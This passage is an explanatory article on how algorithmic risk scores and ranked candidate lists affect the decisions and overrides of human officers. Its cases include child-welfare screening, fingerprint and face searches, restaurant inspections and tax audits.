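# How automated risk rankings shape officers' decisions and overrides

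## What a risk ranking is and how to measure its influence

A risk ranking orders people, places or cases by how likely some unwanted event is, or by how urgently an agency should act. Public agencies use software to rank cases when they have more than their staff can handle, for example when deciding which restaurant to inspect this week, which call about a child to investigate or which defendant to hold before trial. The software gives each case a risk score, which is a number or a band, and often recommends an action. An officer, who may be a judge, a caseworker, an inspector or a member of the police, then makes the decision. Officers can usually override the recommendation, meaning they can decide differently. An upward override is more severe than the recommendation, such as detaining someone when the recommendation was release, and a downward override is more lenient.

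Most of these tools are simpler than the term "artificial intelligence" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, finds that most instruments in use appear to rest on classical statistics. The Public Safety Assessment, a well-known US pretrial tool, combines nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers. The tools also rank imperfectly, so officers have real errors to catch. One common measure of ranking accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a tool places a randomly chosen person who went on to offend (or miss court) above a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In one systematic review, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, which means they put about 27 to 36 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

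### One case from data to decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker either screens each call in, which sends it for investigation, or screens it out, which closes it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the role of the county's software in this decision.

The data come from county records on everyone connected with the call: demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The developers trained two models on calls from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimates the chance that the child will later be placed outside the home, and the other the chance of another call about the same child. Developers choose these outcomes, ideally with the agency's approval, and the choice affects every later step. Both outcomes are easy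 to count, unlike harm to a child, which is what the county wants to prevent.

Next the software converts each probability into a whole-number score from 1 to 20. The score is a rank, with each number covering a twentieth of cases, so a 20 puts a child in the riskiest twentieth but does not mean twenty times the risk of a 1. The call worker's screen shows the highest score from either model for any child on the call, so one high-scoring sibling raises the whole case's score. Many families would have ranked differently if the screen showed an average instead.

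Smaller technical choices can also change a person's rank. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to score applicants to a selective US university. The models used the same method and the same kinds of information, and were about equally accurate. They differed only in the past years of data they were trained on, yet they placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

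The next step is to choose a cut-off. In Allegheny County, a placement score of 18 or more for any child triggers the label "mandatory screen-in". Statistics cannot settle where the cut-off belongs, because a lower one flags more people who would have done no harm and a higher one misses more who will. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice normative. Agency managers should make it, and they should also decide what staff must do to depart from the recommendation. In Allegheny County, a supervisor must approve screening out a flagged call.

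Some agencies also use the score to order cases. Managers and software designers decide whether officers see the whole list, a few broad bands, or only the next case in a queue. They can also leave the order to the officer. The university in the admissions study, for example, let its staff use scores to decide which applications to read early. The call worker in Allegheny County deals with one call, its score, the underlying records and what the caller said. The officer makes only the final decision, after other people have settled much of it.

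### How officers respond

Researchers have given names to several ways in which a ranking can bend a decision, or fail to.

An order effect is a change in judgement caused by an item's place in a list. For example, a fingerprint examiner might declare a match with a print at the top of a list but reject the same print if it were in twentieth place.

A default is the decision that stands unless the officer takes a further step. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) is the classic source on how defaults influence choices. It found that people in experiments disproportionately kept whatever option was already in place, and that university staff did the same with their health plans and retirement programmes. For a call worker, "screen in" is a default whenever screening out needs a second person's approval.

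Automation bias occurs when an officer follows a tool that is wrong, or misses something the tool failed to flag, despite having the information to notice. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes their definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, such as investigating a family because of a high score when the file plainly shows that the score is based on someone else's record. An omission error is failing to act because no prompt came.

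Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that prompted them, and Skitka's team told them that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students who never had it. On six others the aid gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these prompts. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

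Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Automation bias is a pattern of errors that occur when a tool fails, so a tool can cause many of these errors and still improve overall accuracy.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does in hospitals.

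Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked everyone to choose whether to stake their pay on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A typical case is an admissions officer who sees a model misjudge one student's grades and ignores it from then on.

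Selective adherence means following a tool when it agrees with one's prior view or stereotype and departing from it otherwise. The idea comes from experiments on public-sector decisions about teachers. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. The same experiments found no automation bias. An officer who adheres selectively can have an ordinary override rate and still treat two groups differently.

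It is not obvious whether automation bias or algorithm aversion should be stronger in a public agency. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, most evidence for automation bias comes from diagnosis, where a true answer exists and the person could have checked it on a gauge or a scan. Algorithm aversion turns up mainly in forecasting, where every method makes visible mistakes. Risk scores are forecasts, which may partly explain why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance among judges so far, although they had few high-quality studies to review.

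### Why officers follow or depart

The simplest explanation for why officers follow a tool is limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that people stop checking automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened with experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. An officer with sixty open files has a good reason to rely on the score for some of them instead of reading them.

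A number can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which later judgement moves too little. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* describes how this could happen with software that estimates how much of an essay a machine wrote. The teacher sees "AI content: 87%" before reading the essay closely, and the figure looks precise even to someone who knows the software makes mistakes. On this account, when an officer sees a score matters as well as its value, because an officer who has already formed a view is harder to anchor.

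Officers may also follow a ranking because departing from it takes more effort. Departing may require a written reason, a phone call or a supervisor's approval, while agreeing takes a click. An officer who only slightly doubts the ranking will often go along with it to avoid the trouble. This can happen without any bias, because the cause is a rule that managers wrote. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise treats technical design and the organisation as sources of automation bias alongside the user.

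Officers are also more likely to be blamed for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would not have. The first mistake produces a victim and a dated record with the officer's name on it, but no event reveals the second. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the same point about lenders, who see which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. A high score widens the difference in blame, because releasing someone despite a written warning looks worse afterwards than releasing someone when there was no warning. Officers are therefore probably more willing to override a score upward than downward, unless detention or investigation also burdens them.

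Accountability can also make people more careful. *Check the box!*, a study of staff selection, cites earlier flight simulations in which people held responsible for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Telling people about the bias and urging them to verify the system also reduced it, but adding a second crew member did not. The effect of accountability seems to depend on whether officers must answer for being right or for having followed the tool.

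### What an override rate leaves out

Agencies often report how frequently officers override a tool's recommendations, because the figure is easy to compute. Suppose two officers each review the same 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50. Both have an override rate of 5%.

| | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
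| Officer A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 − 40 + 10 = 70 |
| Officer B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 |

Officer B's overrides are exactly as accurate as overrides chosen at random. One recommendation in ten is wrong, so 50 random overrides would correct about five errors and introduce about 45. In a yes-or-no choice, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding improves on the tool's accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right.

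Errors are rarely equally harmful, but that rule weights them equally. Suppose each of Officer A's 40 repairs spares a restaurant an unnecessary inspection, while each of the 10 new errors leaves a dangerous kitchen uninspected. Officer A has then done net harm if missing one dangerous kitchen is worse than making four unnecessary inspections. A single rate that combines upward and downward overrides doesn't show this.

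A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Officers may be deferring to the tool without reviewing the files, or they may be reading every file and independently reaching the same conclusions. The agency may also have edited the tool until its recommendations matched officers' decisions, as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement did when it removed "release" from its detention tool's recommendations.

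The admissions experiment shows that decisions can agree with a score without being much influenced by it. Admission rates rose steadily with the score on the screen, but the developers had trained both models to predict the university's past decisions, so this pattern was likely even if staff ignored the scores. Because the two models often disagreed, Lee and colleagues could measure influence by randomly choosing which score staff saw. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when staff saw the higher score (roughly 4.4% versus 4.0%), a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

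The margin of error allows for a rise of about one point, a relative increase of a quarter, so the scores may still have had a modest influence. The university also set no cut-off score that triggered action and required no approval for decisions that departed from the scores, so the finding may not apply to a tool that sets a default decision.

Officers may override a score they trust because it covers only one of the considerations they have to weigh, so a high override rate does not show distrust. For example, a call worker may accept that a family's long-term risk is high and still screen out the call because investigators visited last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against equating adherence with trust.

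### The comparison that is usually missing

To measure how a tool affects decisions, we need to know what officers would have decided without it. Officer A made 70 wrong decisions with the tool. If the same officer would have made 60 unaided, the tool made the officer's decisions worse, despite some excellent overrides. If the officer would have made 120, the tool prevented 50 errors. Even Officer B's 140 wrong decisions would be an improvement if that officer would have made 200 unaided. The table of overrides doesn't show which of these possibilities is true.

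Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are often confused: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than an officer, and whether an officer decides better with it than without it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions if they ignore it, or if they follow it where it predicts poorly and override it where it predicts well.

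An officer can't decide the same case with and without advice and approach it fresh both times, so the practical substitute is to compare two groups of similar cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation while a human decides all of them, a design that can be used even where the law forbids automated decisions. Comparing the years before and after a tool's introduction is easier but gives weaker evidence, because budgets, laws and caseloads tend to change at the same time.

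### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a good comparison of decisions does not show which decisions were right. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this bail example and credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with the usual name for the problem, "selective labels." The "label" is the outcome, and earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed.

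The gap affects overrides in only one direction. Evaluators of bail decisions can assess downward overrides, where the judge releases someone the tool recommended detaining, because they can see what happens after release. They can't do this for upward overrides, where the judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing. The reverse is true of inspections. Inspectors find violations only in the places they visit, so evaluators can assess an override that adds an inspection but not one that skips an inspection. Child protection resembles inspections. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that foster care placement is observed only among cases that were screened in.

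Judges may act on things missing from the data, such as remorse in court or a gang tattoo. If they do, detained and released people with the same score differ in ways the score does not capture, so researchers can't assume that the detained would have behaved like the released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only by assuming that release depended on recorded facts alone and that every type of defendant had some chance of it. Where judges know more than the records contain, the paper gives a range. Some economists instead study courts that assign cases to judges at random, and look at how defendants behave when a lenient judge releases them but a strict judge would have jailed them.

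Randomising which cases get the advice lets researchers estimate how it changes the number of errors, even though they can't know what each detained person would have done if released. Suppose judges decide 1,000 randomly assigned cases without a tool and another 1,000 with one. Without it they release 700 people, of whom 140 offend. With it they release 720, of whom 130 offend, so wrongful releases fall by 10. Wrongful detentions can't be observed directly, but because the cases were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would not have offended if released. The judges released 560 of those people without the tool and 590 with it, so they wrongly detained about 30 fewer with it. Total errors therefore fall by about 40.

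This arithmetic rests on a result from Ben-Michael and colleagues. According to D'Amour, the result holds only if a person's behaviour depends on the decision and not on whether a tool advised it, and if one person's decision does not affect another's outcome. The second condition is harder to meet where cases compete for the same inspectors or beds.

This method cannot show how the tool would do on its own. For example, judges working without advice might detain 150 people in 1,000 whom the tool would have released. The tool would make 150 more errors than the judges on these people if all of them would have offended, and 150 fewer if none would have. Narrowing that 300-error range requires another source of information, such as a second group of judges who released some similar people.

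Outcome data, where they exist, come from records that officials made. Studies use rearrest as a proxy for crime, but rearrests rise when police patrol more, whether or not anyone's behaviour has changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more confidence in studies that count missed court dates, which depend much less on how many police are on patrol.

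## Fingerprint and face searches: what the order of a list does to examiners

Police forces and passport offices search large databases to identify a fingerprint or face. The search returns a ranked list of candidates, and a person decides whether any of them matches. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the steps for fingerprints (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system). An examiner first checks that a mark from a crime scene is clear enough to search. The software, the examiner or both then map where its ridges end or split. The system compares this map with those of the stored prints and lists the most similar prints, usually with a score. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the mark by eye. Face searches work similarly, but the software turns each photograph into a set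 of numbers and scores how close two sets are.

These lists rank people by similarity, not risk. The examiner has both images on the screen and judges whether the mark came from that person's finger, which is a question of fact rather than a prediction. At most one person on the list is the right answer, whereas an inspector with a ranked list of restaurants may find several that deserve a visit and may have good reasons to skip the first. Error rates from these studies therefore can't be used to estimate error rates in bail or child protection. The way people treat a sorted list may carry over, including whether they look harder at the top and whether a score or label changes how much evidence they want before saying yes.

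Researchers can test the effect of list order more cleanly with fingerprints than with risk scores, because they know which print matches and can change its position. They can show the matching print first to one examiner and last to another. If they assign the lists fairly, a consistent difference in how examiners judge that print must come from its position. With a list of families or defendants, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and the agency may never learn some of them.

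### Moving the matching print

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports the main experiment of this kind, which Dror and colleagues also published as a journal article in 2012. They sent lists to 23 working fingerprint examiners, who compared the prints as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in a study. For each of 160 marks of medium or low quality, the researchers made five versions of the list, with the matching print first, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth), last, or missing. Half of the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20.

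Each examiner saw one version of the list for each mark and had to judge every candidate on it as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200, of which 1,832 involved a true match. Examiners missed 502 of these matches (27.4%), either by excluding the print or by calling it inconclusive. The misses were not concentrated at the bottom of the list.

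| Position of the matching print | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Differences of this size would turn up by chance about a third of the time even if position had no effect.

Examiners spent significantly longer on a matching print when it was first on the list than when it was anywhere else. This was true even compared with last place, where the recorded times were too high because they included the time taken to submit the finished list. Examiners missed more matches when they compared prints quickly. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match below first place than one in first place, but this gap shrank when they took longer.

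Dror and Wertheim conclude that the ranking leads examiners to spend less time on lower candidates and so to miss some matches. The data fit that account but don't establish it. The researchers tested how position and time combine only after a simple comparison of positions showed no effect, and they merged the three lower positions for that test. They did not control how long examiners took, and they acknowledge they can't show that haste caused the errors. If hurrying through the lower candidates had caused many missed identifications, the table above would probably show it.

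False identifications were far rarer, at 49 in 55,200 comparisons, but they did cluster in the first two places. In 37 of the 49, the examiner had selected more than one candidate from the same list as a match, which suggests a slip such as a double click. Most of the other 12 were also near the top. But wrong candidates near the top also look most like the mark, so similarity could explain the cluster as well as position could.

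Dror and Wertheim try to separate the two by looking at lists where the true match was further down. On the 20-candidate lists, all four false identifications of this kind were of candidates in first or second place, but all four were also among the probable slips. Without the slips, the 10-candidate lists contain too few errors for a statistically significant result.

Two more experiments of about the same size gave mixed results. In one, the researchers scrambled some of the lists, and the odds of missing a match rose by nearly half. Scrambling also gave the matching print a lower score on average, so the lower scores may explain some of the rise. False identifications again clustered at the top, even though the top candidate on a scrambled list was no longer the most similar one. This is probably the best evidence that position itself contributes to false identifications, but it rests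 on 31 errors across scrambled and unscrambled lists. In the other, neither scrambling nor position had a significant overall effect on misses, and position did not affect the time examiners took. Together, the three experiments make it plausible that examiners favour the top of a list, but give little reason to think that this changes many final decisions.

### Long lists and close look-alikes

Dror and Wertheim drew their candidates from just over 3,000 sets of prints. Police databases can hold tens of millions, and a bigger database gives the software more chances to return a close match from the wrong person. If face recognition software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 10 million photographs will return about ten strangers. In 2004, a fingerprint search returned Brandon Mayfield's print, which was remarkably similar to a print from the Madrid train bombings,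 and the FBI wrongly identified him as the source.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well passport staff can tell an applicant from look-alikes. The Australian Passport Office searches its existing photographs for each applicant's face to catch people who apply under a second name. The researchers used the office's software to find the eight faces most similar to each real application photograph, from more than a million. On half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Staff had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

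The 24 staff who check such lists as one of many duties were right 48.1% of the time. Forty-eight untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Accuracy did not rise with years in the job. Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, scored 69.1%. They picked a wrong face less often than the others, but were just as likely to say the applicant was absent when the applicant's photograph was in the list.

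White and colleagues put the faces in random positions, so their experiment can't show an order effect, but it does show that people make many errors even without a ranking to mislead them. The exact error rates may not apply to passport offices today, because the software predates deep learning, the specialist group was very small, and real fraud is much rarer than the experiment's one list in two. The researchers cite an estimate of 1 application in 400, and people tend to overlook things that rarely turn up.

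More accurate face-matching software can make the examiner's job harder. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, describe work by Clothier and colleagues that compared older software with newer, more accurate versions. The newer software filled the list with closer look-alikes, and examiners did worse both at picking the right face when it was there and at rejecting the whole list when it was not.

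Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found a similar pattern with current commercial software. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that one of four algorithms would wrongly match. A stricter threshold lets fewer false matches through, but the volunteers caught a smaller share of those it would let through. They also caught some algorithms' errors more often than others', although the four algorithms were about equally accurate. An agency therefore can't assume that human review will remove a fixed fraction of a tool's errors.

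List length also matters, at least for very long lists. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces produced more false alarms, fewer correct picks and slower answers than shorter lists, for both experienced reviewers and beginners. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people whose search had failed tended to guess. Slow answers were therefore a bad sign, the reverse of what the fingerprint experiment found.

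In the case that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, the Michigan State Police search returned an even longer list, with 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, so examiners can evidently make mistakes below the first few places too.

A witness can then repeat the error, because police may put the chosen face in a photo line-up. Argueta and colleagues tested line-ups in which the suspect was an innocent look-alike from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The larger the database, the more likely people were to pick the innocent person and the more confident they were. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up after a face recognition search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

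### Labels and scores

Candidate lists often include a score as well as an order, and some systems label two faces as a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such labels on 343 volunteers (after excluding 33 who failed a check with celebrity faces). Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces, one pair at a time and with no candidate list. Some saw no labels. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers attributed the labels either to a computer or to a human. For each pair, about half of the volunteers who saw labels saw "same person" and the rest saw "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

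| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

These figures suggest that the labels changed how much resemblance people required before they said "same". A "same person" label led them to accept more true matches and more false ones. If the labels had instead distracted people and made them worse at telling faces apart, those who saw labels would have made more errors of both kinds. Howard and colleagues found no significant change in this ability. The labels were equally influential whether they came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted computers'.

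The effect can grow when the task gets harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels swayed people more when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on the software when they had less time. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people followed the labels despite instructions to ignore them. For risk tools, the closest parallel to a label is a recommendation, such as "release" or "detain", not a place on a list.

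Scores seem to have less influence than labels. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 adults recruited online to compare a robber's face with three candidates from a supposed face recognition search. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with 98 as more similar to the robber (4.21 on average) than those with 90 (3.58) or 84 (3.20). Yet the scores did not affect whom participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84.

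The candidate with the score of 98 was also always listed first, so the higher ratings could be due to position instead of the score. Even together, the high score and first place did not change identifications. Personal history had more effect. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly gave each candidate a short biography, and 51.2% of the people who picked someone chose the candidate with a supposed record of similar crimes, compared with about a third expected by chance.

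The experiment has serious limits as a guide to police work. The participants were not examiners, they completed only two searches, and 128 of the 149 did worse on an attention check than the researchers had planned to allow. The true culprit was never among the candidates, so the experiment can't show whether scores also help people find the right person. The score task used white faces and the biography task used Black faces, so the two are hard to compare.

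### Shuffling lists, hiding scores and shortening lists

The most direct remedy for an order effect is to shuffle the list. According to Gibb and Riemen, the Dutch national police were considering this in 2023, along with removing the score, but wanted more research first.

How much time shuffling adds depends on whether examiners may stop once they find a match. Suppose a list of 20 contains the match, which is in first place 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any other place. An examiner who starts at the top and stops at the match will make 1.5 comparisons on average. If the list is shuffled, the average is 10.5. Where the laboratory requires examiners to compare every candidate, as in Dror and Wertheim's experiment, shuffling adds no comparisons. It also adds none when the list has no match, which is the usual result in casework. Shuffling might still make the work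 take longer if examiners start to give every candidate the time they used to give the first.

Dror and Wertheim gave working examiners scrambled lists, which led to more misses in one experiment and made no clear difference in another. These experiments did not quite test open shuffling as a remedy, because the examiners thought they were doing ordinary casework and had no reason to distrust the order. An examiner who knows the list is shuffled has no reason to favour the top. There seems to be no published trial of openly shuffled lists with working examiners.

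Hiding the score creates a different problem, because it removes useful information. In *Next Generation Identification system*, a study of the FBI's fingerprint search, the gap between the first and second scores was the best indicator that the first candidate was the true match. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people judged faces more accurately with a face recognition system's decisions than without them. They still did worse than the software alone, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors.

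As a compromise, Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the score until the examiner has recorded a decision, then allowing a documented change. Examiners would still see the score, but they would have to look at some cases twice. The records would show how often the score changed someone's mind. They also suggest showing candidates one at a time, much as UK immigration enforcement officers receive cases from a queue. Their experiment did not test either idea.

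The Dutch police already keep names and most case details from the examiner. Two more examiners then check each match, the second without seeing any earlier conclusion. These steps protect against the influence of a criminal record or a colleague's opinion, but take more staff time per match.

Shorter lists have the best support. Heyer and colleagues tested list length on experienced reviewers and found that they were slower and less accurate with long lists. The benefit probably comes from shortening very long lists, since Dror and Wertheim found no difference in misses between lists of 10 and 20.

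A shorter list may leave out the right person. In a benchmark test, the face recognition software that White and colleagues used put a matching photograph in the top eight about 90% of the time, so a list of eight would have missed the match in about one search in ten. More accurate software reduces this risk, and the FBI's examiners now compare fewer candidates per search because their software has improved.

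Searches also miss people for reasons unrelated to where the list is cut off. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science centre at Iowa State University, reports a test in which fingerprint examiners made no false identifications and missed only two matches when the search had returned the right candidate. They also concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match, although the source was in the database. In nearly all of those cases, the search had not returned the right print, so reordering the list would not have helped.

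## Restaurant inspections and tax audits: ranked lists that officials may depart from

An inspector with a list of restaurants rarely has time to visit them all and can skip one by going somewhere else, whereas fingerprint examiners often have to compare every candidate on a list. In two field studies, restaurant inspectors in Boston and tax inspectors in Senegal received a mix of targets they had chosen and targets an algorithm had chosen, and researchers recorded which ones they pursued. Both groups favoured their own choices. In Boston, this probably led inspectors to find fewer violations than they could have, but in Senegal the inspectors' choices uncovered more tax evasion than the algorithm's.

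### Boston's restaurant lists

Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, who changed neighbourhoods every two years. They were responsible for visiting each restaurant at least twice a year, but had time to reach only about 40% of the restaurants. The head inspector therefore wanted them to start with those that posed the greatest risk to public health. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a trial of three ways to find those restaurants. An early draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), names the city and dates the trial to February and March 2016.

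At the start of each two-week period, inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city's data team produced two more rankings. One used the average number of violations at each restaurant's past inspections. The other used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, trained on past inspections and on data from the review website Yelp.

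The data team took equal numbers of restaurants from the top of each ranking, usually 15 to 21, then removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into one list. The city asked inspectors to work down this list. Because the order was random, it can't explain why inspectors preferred some kinds of restaurant to others. Inspectors knew that the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but the city did not tell them that an algorithm had picked these. They reportedly liked the idea of using data, so algorithm aversion is also an unlikely explanation.

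The lists contained 1,042 restaurants, and inspectors visited 361. They had to skip about two in three, so skipping one did not in itself mean rejecting the advice. In a later draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) compare the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. The violation scores count a minor fault as 1 point, a critical one as 2, and one that risks food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration, as 5.

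| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation score when inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past-violations average only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or three methods | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had picked as one that only an algorithm had picked, and nearly all of them showed this preference. Yet they found about five more points of violations per visit at the algorithms' picks than at their own, equivalent to one more food-poisoning risk. The two algorithms did about equally well, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. A city could calculate one of them, an average of past violations, in a spreadsheet.

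These figures give a rough estimate of how much the inspectors' preference reduced the violations they found. In 280 visits to restaurants in the table, they found about 2,580 points of violations. If they had visited the same share of every group, they would have found about 2,890 points in the same number of visits, or 12% more. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm had picked, they would have found about 3,640, or 41% more.

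Both estimates assume that, within each group, the restaurants inspectors skipped were about as dirty as the ones they visited, which nobody can check. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had visited mainly the algorithms' highest-ranked picks, which could have inflated the algorithms' results. But inspectors may have used their own knowledge to choose the dirtiest of the algorithms' picks, and comparing ranks would not reveal that. The gap is large enough that the algorithms probably found worse restaurants, but the gain from following them fully could be well below 41%.

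The inspectors' ranking may also be an imperfect measure of how well they could predict violations, because they listed restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. They had a reason to put risky restaurants first, since a complaint about one they had not yet visited would add to their work. But an inspector who also considered other things could have made a reasonable plan that predicted violations poorly.

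### What Boston's inspectors chose instead

When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, the most common answer was that it did not account for distance. Travel takes time, and the department encouraged inspectors to group nearby visits. But the restaurant an algorithm selected was often closer than the one the inspector drove to next. This comparison considers one trip at a time, so it could make a well-planned day look inefficient. That is less likely here because inspectors generally did not plan their days in advance.

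Other goals don't explain the inspectors' choices much better. The restaurants they visited had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, only slightly longer than the 172 days for those they skipped. The inspectors' picks did not have more of the most serious violations than the algorithms' picks, or noticeably more customers, judging by the number of Yelp reviews.

Inspectors favoured certain kinds of restaurant. The restaurants they picked had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 years for those picked by the past-violations average and 1.7 years for those picked by the random forest. Chains made up 10% of the inspectors' picks, 4% of the past-violations picks and none of the random forest's. People involved in the trial said inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older and cheaper places. An inspector who skipped a new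 independent café to visit an old chain restaurant may therefore have been following a rule of thumb learned on the job. This explanation is tentative because most of these differences were small.

The algorithms' choices raised a fairness problem that the violation scores do not measure. In a 2019 draft, Glaeser and colleagues reported that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and that some inspection departments were sensitive about this. Inspectors who departed from the list might have spread inspections more fairly, intentionally or not, so Glaeser and colleagues do not call the departures bad decisions.

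Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then went back to a system based on complaints and the number of inspections due. Kim and colleagues also interviewed officials at 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to set their own priorities. In one department described in the 2022 draft, 14 of 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations, and only four used them every week.

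### Senegal's tax audits

Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited, using rules of thumb such as avoiding small firms and those audited recently. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half.

*How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the score worked. The score compared each firm's tax returns with customs records, government payments to the firm and reports from its trading partners. A firm would look suspicious, for example, if it declared less revenue than the government alone had paid it. The score also compared each firm with similar firms to find unusual returns. The researchers then ranked firms within comparable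 groups. They used a simple formula instead of machine learning, partly so that inspectors could understand it and partly because there were few records of past audits to train a model on.

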